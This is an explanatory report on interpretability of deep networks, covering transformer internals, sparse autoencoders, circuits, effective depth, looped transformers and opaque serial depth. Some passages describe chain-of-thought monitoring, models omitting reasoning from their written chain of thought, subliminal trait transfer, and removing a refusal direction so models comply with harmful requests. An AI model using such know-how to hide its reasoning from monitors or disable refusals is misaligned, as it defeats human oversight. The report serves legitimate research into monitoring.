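# Capability and interpretability in deep networks: the effects of depth, fine-tuning and opaque training data

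## What does it mean to interpret a network, and when is its training data opaque?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. People choose the network's layout and training procedure, and training then sets the weights. Interpretability is the attempt to work out the rules that the trained network follows, since nobody wrote them down.

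In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap". They warn that the gap may widen as models grow. Whether greater capability itself makes networks harder to understand is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as understanding.

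*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) separates explainability, which concerns why a system gave a certain output, from interpretability, which concerns how the system works inside. A bank could explain a refused loan by citing the applicant's income without knowing how its network combined income with everything else. Most of the work relevant to this report is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's inner computation and try to translate it into an algorithm that a person can follow. The paper repeats Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the machine code is available but the variable names and comments are missing.

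### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer processes the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.

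The vectors pass up through the layers, each of which has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the word "of", the layer computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and each earlier one. Each of these positions also has a value, and the better its key matches the query, the larger the share of its value that attention copies to "of". Information about the Colosseum can therefore reach the position of "of". The second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and compresses the result back to the original length.

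Both components add their output to the vector they received and leave the old content in place. Barez and colleagues write one layer, with its normalisation steps left out, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its addition. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, and the numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input are its activations. Because everything is a sum, the vector at the top equals the starting vector plus whatever each component added on the way. An analyst can therefore ask how much any one component contributed, which is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of work.

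After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the vector at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If "Rome" has the highest probability, the model will probably output it. The model then runs again on the text with the new token added.

That loop lets a model produce a chain of thought, which is text it writes for itself before it answers. If asked how many letters are in the name of Italy's capital, the model can write "Rome" first and then count the letters in the word it has written. A model that must answer immediately has to work out both the city and the length of its name in the layers between the question and the next token.

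### What training optimises

Pretraining, the longest phase, minimises cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Rome", a model that gave it a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and a model that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Training averages this loss over trillions of tokens of text.

Imitation fine-tuning, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same loss but trains the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating example answers, a person or a program scores them, and training raises the expected score, often minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the scorer sees only the final answer, the objective doesn't directly constrain the chain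 of thought that led to it. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. Its classic form minimises the divergence between the two models' probabilities for each next token, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities for less likely tokens as well as for the most likely one. Another form, which takes less compute, fine-tunes the student on text that the teacher wrote.

The standard forms of these objectives contain no term for whether a person can follow the computation, so any legibility in a trained network is a by-product.

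### Features and superposition

Some neurons in a network each represent one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Researchers have therefore moved from interpreting individual neurons to interpreting features. A feature is a direction in activation space, which can span many neurons, that represents something the network has detected or is about to use.

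A toy layer with two neurons and three features shows how this happens. The feature "building" lies along the first neuron, at (1, 0), and "ancient" lies along the second, at (0, 1). No neuron is left for "Italian", so training places it between them, at (0.6, 0.8). A text about Italian football, with "Italian" at strength 2, produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). Both neurons fire, though the text mentions no building and nothing ancient. Someone watching only the first neuron would see it respond to both buildings and Italian football.

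Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Sharing causes little interference as long as few features are active at the same time. It also causes less interference in higher dimensions, because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions.

Superposition fits what researchers see in language models, but it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent every feature separately, and that feature-extraction methods can return sensible-looking features where no superposition exists. Treating features as directions is also only an approximation. Some concepts seem to occupy curved or multi-dimensional regions of activation space, and a method that looks for single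 directions will miss them or split them up.

### The basic tools

Some tools only read a network's internal state. Others change that state and measure the effect on the output, and only these can show that the network uses what the analyst has found.

The logit lens is a reading method. It applies the final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, computing $W_U h_\ell$, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. On the Colosseum sentence, the lower layers might give vague guesses, with "Rome" becoming more likely in the upper ones. The method is limited because an intermediate vector may not be in the format that the final matrix was trained to decode.

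A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from activations, for instance whether a sentence is about Italy. High accuracy means the information is present, but later layers may ignore it, and a powerful enough probe can succeed by learning the task itself. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

Activation patching intervenes. The analyst runs the model on a second sentence, say one about the Eiffel Tower, and transplants some of its activations into the run about the Colosseum. The measure of importance is

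$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ could be the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". If $M$ stands at 6 before the transplant and at −2 after it, the effect is 8, and the transplanted activations evidently carried much of the information about which city to name.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The usual method averages the activations over prompts that produce a behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that do not, and adds some multiple of the difference. Researchers have found that adding one such direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them comply with harmful ones. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several ways the network represents refusal.

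All of these need the analyst to have something in mind beforehand, a word or a property or a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder $D$ adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild $h$. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

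$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity constraint, which multiplies the sum of the absolute feature strengths by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets.

The football text has $h = (1.2, 1.6)$. With a dictionary that holds the three directions and $\lambda = 0.1$, the SAE can rebuild $h$ with zero error in two ways. It can use "Italian" at strength 2, with a penalty of 0.2, or "building" at 1.2 plus "ancient" at 1.6, with a penalty of 0.28. The sparser reconstruction therefore has the lower loss. Lowering "Italian" to 1.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.1975, because the error rises to only 0.0025 while the penalty drops to 0.195. The SAE therefore understates the feature's strength, a known defect called shrinkage. The top-k variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the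 $k$ largest strengths.

The example also shows that an SAE relies on sparsity, which is an assumption about how networks store things. If the text had really been about an ancient building, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, the activations would have been identical and the SAE would still have returned "Italian". SAE features are therefore best treated as candidates until an intervention confirms them. For large models, the dictionaries have millions of entries.

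### Features, mechanisms and written reasoning

A person can understand a network's features without understanding its mechanisms, and can follow its written reasoning without understanding either. These three kinds of understanding need different measures.

For single features, researchers can test whether people can predict when and where a feature fires. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) did this with six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They showed each participant a synthetic picture that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs on which it fires strongly, and heatmaps marking where it fires in those photographs. The participant then clicked where the feature should appear in a new photograph. Chance performance scores 0.5 for every feature, however much of the image the feature covers, so scores from different models are comparable. Committing to a location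 is also a harder test than saying whether an explanation seems clear.

Recognising the parts of a network does not explain how they work together. The mechanism that does is usually a circuit, a small part of the network that suffices to produce a particular behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe an unusually complete circuit. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, and studied how one of them closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the copied signal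 determines which mark comes next. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by circuit size. For each of 20 tasks, they prune away nodes, freezing each at its average activation, until they have the smallest circuit that still does the task well enough, and then count its edges. They also find that deleting only the circuit's nodes severely harms performance on the task. They acknowledge that size is only a proxy for understanding, since a small circuit could still be very hard to understand. Circuits in ordinary networks are rarely so clean. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

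Written reasoning is the most accessible of the three because anyone can read it. Monitorability measures how well a reader of a model's reasoning and actions can tell what the model is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term broadly, to include a system's outputs and any other available evidence. For the chain of thought, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits it into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed. A model can do well on both and still have reached its answer by another route. Whether the text reflects the route the model took is called faithfulness, and it needs separate tests.

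*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. One reason is that a model can leave out of its chain of thought any reasoning it can do without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore uses no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can solve when it must answer without a chain of thought, as one of two indirect gauges of monitorability.

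### Three senses of opaque data

People who cannot interpret a network's workings often cannot inspect its training data either, for reasons that vary from case to case.

Training data can be opaque because the developer has not disclosed it. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 but not the training text, so outsiders cannot inspect the documents that shaped those weights.

Disclosed training data can be too large for a person to read. FineWeb, a collection of web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, is free to download and contains about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute nonstop would need about 95,000 years to finish it. Software can search the collection much faster, but only for things that somebody thought to look for.

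A model can also learn things from its training data that no reader can see there. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait of another model by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated.

These kinds of opacity need different remedies. Publishing the data deals with non-disclosure, and better search and sampling help when the dataset is very large. Neither helps with a list of numbers that looks harmless to every reader. In that case, the evidence has to come from the trained network, through its behavior or what the tools above can find inside it.

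### Cost, correlation and lag

People who say that powerful networks are hard to understand may be making any of three claims. The tradeoff claim is that, for a given training budget, making a network more interpretable lowers its performance. Researchers can test this by training the same network with and without an interpretability constraint. The correlation claim is that, among the networks people build, the more capable ones are less interpretable. Testing this requires comparing many existing models. The lag claim is that interpretability methods improve more slowly than the models do, and testing it requires a comparison over time.

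An invented example shows the difference between them. A laboratory trains a small network and a large one, each with and without a constraint that favours simple circuits.

| Network | Test score | Edges in a typical circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Small, constrained | 55 | 50 |
| Small, ordinary | 60 | 200 |
| Large, constrained | 75 | 30 |
| Large, ordinary | 80 | 120 |

The cost claim holds, since the constraint lowers the score by five points at either size. The correlation claim fails because the rank correlation between score and circuit size across the four networks is exactly zero, and within each version the larger network has both the better score and the smaller circuits. The lag claim also fails if the laboratory's tools can already trace circuits of 200 edges. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. Forcing more weights to zero in a network of fixed size shrank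 the circuits but hurt performance, while enlarging the network and keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrank the circuits and improved performance.

The correlation claim could hold without the cost claim if the strongest models happened to share a training method that scatters their features, and another method would have given the same performance with less scattered features. The lag claim could hold without either of the others. Gao and colleagues spent about a working day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. At that rate, researchers would fall behind even if every new model were as legible as the one before, because a single model has far more behaviours than researchers have days to study them.

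## What do extra layers add to performance, and what do they do to the computation inside?

Adding layers is a common way to make a network more capable. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can compute before it outputs a token. To name the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, a model could retrieve "Italy" in one layer and use it to retrieve "Rome" in a later one. A one-layer model would have to learn the answer as a separate fact.

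Some functions also need far more neurons in a shallow network than in a deep one. Take the function that equals $2x$ from 0 to 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ from 0.5 to 1. Its graph has one peak, and a layer of two neurons can compute it. If a second such layer takes the output of the first, the graph has two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of straight segments. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in all, produce 1,024 segments. In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the same graph takes at least 1,023 neurons. Matus Telgarsky used zigzags of this kind in 2016 to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the expressive advantage of depth. The theorem covers only what a deep network can represent, and it takes experiments to find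 out whether training reaches such solutions.

Very deep networks used to be hard to train. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. In a plain stack of layers, the gradient that reaches the bottom is a product with one factor per layer. If every factor were 0.9, only about half a per cent of the gradient would remain after 50 layers. Residual connections, the additions that form the residual stream, became standard after image-recognition networks passed 100 layers in 2015. They make each factor one plus a correction, so the gradient still reaches the bottom layers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, point out that this solves only the training problem, since a network can train well while its upper layers contribute little.

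### Depth against width

A conventional transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has roughly $12Ld^2 + 2Vd$ parameters. Ignoring the vocabulary term, a developer who doubles the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed has to make the vectors about 30 per cent shorter. The practical question is whether the deeper model with shorter vectors performs better.

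Deeper models generally score better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 pretrained models from a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted performance even after they controlled for width. The models also differed in many other ways, though, including their training data.

Controlled experiments have given conflicting results on whether depth or width should grow faster as models get larger. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. By their formula, ten times the computing power calls for 2.2 times the width and 1.3 times the depth. Their 64-layer model did worse than their 32-layer model, with cross-entropy 0.12 higher, but it also had 7 per cent fewer parameters. Sun and colleagues fitted nearly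 the opposite rule to 152 model shapes, with ten times the parameters calling for 2.9 times the depth and 1.9 times the width. Their models had at most 50 million parameters and read text byte by byte, so I would not expect the same ratios to hold for large models.

DepthBench suggests that results vary partly because the benefit of extra layers depends on how the residual connections work. Wang and colleagues trained ten designs at about 400 million parameters, tuned the learning rate for each, and varied the shape from 16 wide layers to many narrow ones. The table gives the loss on held-out text for the standard design and the two that gained most from depth.

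| Residual design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

Full attention residuals let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers, in learned proportions. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several that the layers mix. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, while the standard design got worse as it became deeper and narrower. At 1.6 billion parameters, full attention residuals still improved with depth, but the trend was no longer clear for hyper-connections. Deeper models also take more time and memory, and the 70-layer model needed nearly 50% more arithmetic than the 16-layer one to process the same text.

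Layers don't all need the same width. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports about 3 per cent lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for models that are wide at both ends and narrow in the middle.

### Counting the paths

Depth ought to make a network much harder to analyse. A single layer with attention $A$ and MLP $M$ turns an input $x$ into

$$x + A(x) + M(x + A(x)).$$

If $M$ were linear, this would split into $x$, $A(x)$, $M(x)$ and $M(A(x))$. Information can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both. Each block doubles the number of paths, so $L$ layers with two blocks each have $2^{2L}$ paths from bottom to top.

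The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 26 layers, which gives $2^{52}$ paths, or about 4.5 quadrillion. The 27-billion-parameter version has 62 layers and $2^{124}$ paths, or about $2 \times 10^{37}$. The larger model is 2.4 times as deep and has almost five sextillion times as many paths.

It is easy to read too much into the path count. MLPs are nonlinear, so the paths interact rather than simply adding up. The count also excludes the separate heads within each attention block and the movement of information between words, both of which would raise it. More importantly, it includes every route that could carry information, whether or not the trained network uses it. There are far fewer pairs of layers, 325 in the smaller model and 1,891 in the larger, and researchers can test every pair for whether one layer depends on the other.

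### What the layers turn out to do

Csordás and colleagues ran such tests, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B working through school mathematics problems. They also checked other Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. They first compared the length of the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the length of the residual stream itself. The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

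Part of that decline occurs simply because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there, the stream would have length 2 after four layers and 8 after 64, so each addition would be smaller relative to the stream. But that decline would be gradual, and the measured drop was abrupt. At the same point, the layers switched from mostly cancelling what was in the stream to mostly reinforcing it.

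The layer-skipping tests are more informative because they intervene. Let $\Delta_l$ be what layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\bar\Delta_l$ what it adds when the researchers skip an earlier layer. The effect of the skip is

$$\frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\|_2}{\|\Delta_l\|_2},$$

which is zero if layer $l$ carries on as before. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed little in the layers above it, and almost nothing at later positions in the text. Yet it altered the model's prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The upper layers therefore matter, but they seem to work largely independently, each adjusting the probabilities for the next token without producing intermediate results for the others.

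If models used their layers to combine partial results, they should rely more on later layers for questions with more steps. Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later computation. In tests with 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with the number of steps in factual questions or the difficulty level of competition mathematics problems. In an arithmetic example, they also replaced the activations for individual tokens with an uninformative average and found that all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same depth, around the middle. A model that worked through the sum in order would have needed the later numbers in deeper layers.

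Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the small model matched one about halfway up the large one. They took this as a sign that the deeper network spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

Qwen 3 32B did not fit the pattern. Its early layers hardly used each other's results from earlier words, and most of this integration began around layer 40. The model seemed to use all its layers, so it is common but not inevitable for the second half of a model's layers to contribute little.

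Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one of their measures, the effective depth is the layer where additions to the residual stream switch from cancelling what is already there to reinforcing it. On school mathematics, the switch came 75 per cent of the way through the layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model and 73 per cent of the way through those of the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models had more effective layers, but these made up roughly the same proportion of the total.

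Hu and colleagues found that models trained to write long chains of thought by imitating the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not use more layers. Models also did not reliably use more layers on harder tasks, which ranged from everyday sentence completion to high-school mathematics contests. The researchers conclude that the gains from long reasoning come from writing more text, not from deeper computation for each token. If so, that would help people who rely on reading the text to follow a model's reasoning.

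Their measures of effective depth are not very reliable, as they acknowledge. For the 32-billion-parameter chat model on school mathematics, the switch from cancelling to reinforcing leaves 17 of the 64 layers above the effective depth. A measure based on where the logit lens's top five words begin to overlap with the model's final top five leaves only three. For the smallest DeepSeek-trained model, a third measure put the effective depth at layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on contest problems, which is hard to believe of the model itself.

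### Why similar layers still help

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, propose that layers reduce error by averaging, which would explain why adding more helps even if the upper layers mostly repeat one kind of work. If each of $L$ layers makes a similar estimate with its own independent error, the typical error of the average falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of this error, so the part of the loss that depth can affect falls as $1/L$, and doubling the depth would halve it.

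Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained to study scaling. They found that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2, give or take 0.3. In the Pythia family of open models, the change made by each middle layer was also roughly inversely proportional to depth. Liu and colleagues saw the same behaviour in small networks they trained to imitate a deeper network with unrelated layers. The match does not prove that language models work this way, since another mechanism could produce the same curve.

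Like models of human language, protein models can also under-use their depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that in seven families of protein models, a subset of layers does most of the useful computation and the rest make small refinements.

### What the tests could miss

Most of these measurements capture the size of a change, but even a small change can decide an answer. If "Rome" and "Milan" have almost equal scores, a slight adjustment can determine which one the model outputs. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) points out in its review of layer-removal studies that a layer can contribute less and still compute something useful. The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues note earlier work in which researchers removed half of a model's layers with little loss on a broad knowledge exam but a larger loss on mathematics.

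The linear maps have a similar weakness. A map can predict most of a large model's activations and still miss the small part that the smaller model lacks, which is where any new computation would be. Csordás and colleagues also tested only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 days of GPU time.

Averaging over many tokens could hide extra computation on a few hard ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using family stories whose answer is a single token. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories get harder as the number of relations in the chain increases from two to ten.

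In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers appeared in the logit lens several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Activation patching showed that information about each relation usually started to spread to other words at lower layers in longer stories. Models therefore vary their use of depth somewhat with difficulty, at least when the task is clean enough to reveal it. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited.

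Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the story task. When every weight could change, the models more clearly reached answers to harder stories in later layers, and they used much more of their depth to combine information. They also lost their general language ability and did poorly on chains longer than those in training. The researchers suggest that ordinary models have to reserve layers for other jobs, such as assembling word pieces into words.

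The last layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, also did more than refine an answer that was already there. On ten-step stories, the logit lens gave the correct answer up to half the time at intermediate layers, but only 10 per cent of the time at the final layer. The prompts did not use the model's expected format, which may explain some of the drop.

All of these studies used open models, most with well under 100 billion parameters. Nobody has published comparable measurements on the leading closed models of 2026, whose layer counts are not public.

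### Easier to interpret, or just duller?

An upper layer that only slightly adjusts next-token probabilities is easy to read with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token predictions and works best in the upper layers. When layers depend only weakly on each other, an analyst can also study one without tracing its effects through dozens of others. But there may be less to find, since a small adjustment to a probability involves no long chain of reasoning.

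Averaging can also hide a layer's contribution from tests that remove one layer at a time. Suppose ten layers each add 0.6 to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", for a total of 6. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 5.4 and the same answer. An analyst might conclude that none of them matters, although together they decide the answer. Liu and colleagues found hints of this when they traced how Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". One group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later group to extract the city. Within each group, the effect of restoring a single activation varied from layer to layer, which suggests that the knowledge was spread across the group.

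DepthBench offers some evidence that later layers depend more on one another when a network makes better use of its depth. Wang and colleagues counted how often skipping one of the later layers strongly changed what a layer above it added. In 32-layer models, this happened for about 1 per cent of layer pairs in the standard design, 7 per cent with hyper-connections and 16 per cent with full attention residuals. Someone analysing either of the last two designs would therefore have more dependencies to trace.

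The logit lens also became harder to use with full attention residuals. In the standard model, its predictions moved steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. With full attention residuals they moved back and forth, because layers near the top could still bring in earlier results. But hyper-connections had the lowest loss of the three designs, and their predictions still moved smoothly towards the answer, though those from early layers were further from it. Better use of depth therefore seems to make a model somewhat harder to interpret, though how much depends on the design. These were small models, and no one tested whether people could understand them.

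For standard transformers, the measurements suggest that the path count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to analyze. If a model with twice the layers has about the same proportion of effective layers, and most of its layers perform familiar computations, then the work of analyzing it may grow roughly in line with the number of layers. This is my inference from the measurements, and none of these studies tested it directly.

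### Layers that run more than once

A developer can also add depth without adding weights. In a looped transformer, some or all of the layers run several times before the model writes the next token. *Looped Transformers* (2026) defines effective recurrent depth as the number of distinct layers in the loop times the number of passes. Ouro 2.6B has 48 layers that run four times, so its effective recurrent depth is 192. Looping also increases opaque serial depth, the length of the longest step-by-step computation between interpretable points such as written words. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping.

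By the path formula, Ouro has $2^{384}$ paths, but it has only 48 distinct layers to understand. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that this repetition simplifies the computation. They ran four looped models for up to 128 passes, and in three of them the activations settled down. Repeatedly halving a number and adding 3 behaves similarly. Starting from 0, the results are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they approach 6. In the three models, the activations at each layer in the loop approached their own stable value, so the network eventually repeated the same cycle on every pass.

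Each pass also tended to repeat the stages of an ordinary transformer, from mixing information between words to refining the next-token prediction, so some of what is known about ordinary models should apply here too. Ouro's activations, unlike those of the other models, never settled, and its stages drifted when Blayney and colleagues ran it for many more passes than it had in training. They reproduced this difference in stability in small models by changing how strongly the stream carried over from one pass to the next.

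A loop that has settled may contribute little. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that separate passes added almost nothing in two looped models, but both had so little training that the result may not be evidence about looping itself. By contrast, *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that looped models used their later layers more than standard models did. Fully looped models were also less robust when researchers intervened on their layers. It remains unsettled whether the passes amount to a hidden chain of thought, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

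Existing tools need changes before they work on these models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Ouro and Huginn, whose four-layer loop they ran 16 times. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect a later layer on average, and uses this to translate the earlier layer's activations into words. They tested it on a riddle that never mentions Italy, about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In an ordinary Qwen model, the lens could follow "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it could follow the concept within a pass but not from one pass to the next, even though "Italy" was present both before and after the boundary.

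The reason appears to be that Ouro converts its results into a form close to output words at the end of each pass, then re-encodes them at the start of the next. The next pass therefore tends to restore the original content and remove any edit, so Wang and Reid had to repeat their edits in every remaining pass. Huginn has no such conversion, but Wang and Reid's readings and edits worked only across about two passes. A lens fitted to one of Huginn's passes was almost identical to those fitted to the others, though, so an analyst could reuse it.

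Ouro's conversion step also lets an analyst read the model's intermediate predictions. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token at the end of every pass, and at those points the logit lens's top word matched the model's final choice up to 92 per cent of the time. One layer before the end of the last pass, they matched 71 per cent of the time.

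## How much can a model compute between the words it writes?

The number of layers is only a rough guide to how much a model can compute before it has to write something down. Researchers can disagree about whether a normalisation step counts as a layer, and an attention layer takes more steps than a simple linear one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead, and uses the count to define opaque serial depth, the longest computation between points that a person can read.

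The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wanted to make an argument from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* precise. If layer 40 of an ordinary transformer computes an intermediate result, only higher layers can use it, unless the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers must therefore go through the chain of thought, where a monitor might see it.

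### Counting operations in sequence

The measure uses circuits from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. There, a circuit is a complete wiring diagram for a function, whereas interpretability researchers use the word for a small part of a trained network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build their circuits from two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. That function must be analytic (roughly, very smooth) or made of analytic pieces, as is the function that sets negative values to zero.

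The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so gates that can work at the same time count only once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up.

Many circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest one:

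$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the function the network computes, $C$ is any circuit that computes it, and $P$ is a path through that circuit. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. This limit rules out lookup tables that list the correct output for every possible input, which can be fairly shallow but grow exponentially in size. Without the limit, a model that reasoned for a billion steps could count as shallow because someone could in principle have stored all its answers in advance.

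The analyst then marks some nodes of the circuit as interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens it reads and writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between marked nodes. A longer chain of thought barely raises it, because every written token is another marked node.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The algorithm of Brown-Cohen and colleagues starts at an interpretable node and follows every branch from it until the branch reaches another interpretable node. It adds up the depths of the operations along each branch and keeps the largest total.

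They work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a depth of 2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. A third hidden layer of four neurons would raise the total to 13. Doubling both hidden layers to eight neurons would raise it only to 11, because each of the two sums would take one more step.

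The same pattern appears in the bounds that they calculated by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at the longest text it accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. In 52 of its 62 layers, attention reaches back over a limited window of text, and each of these layers is 185 steps deep. In the other ten, attention covers the whole text, and each layer is 199 steps deep when the text is 128,000 tokens long. Together the layers take 11,610 steps, and converting tokens to vectors and back adds another 52. Long sums account for most of a layer's depth. Each layer adds up results across a vector of thousands of numbers seven times in succession, and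 each sum takes 13 steps. Shortening the text from 128,000 tokens to 1,000 would save only 140 steps in total.

### Designs with longer opaque paths

A model can have a much longer opaque path if information can pass through its layers again without being written as text. In a recurrent network, a hidden state passes directly from one token to the next. The longest path goes up through all $L$ layers and across all $T$ tokens, so its depth grows with $L + T$. In an ordinary transformer, the depth grows with $L$ and only logarithmically with $T$.

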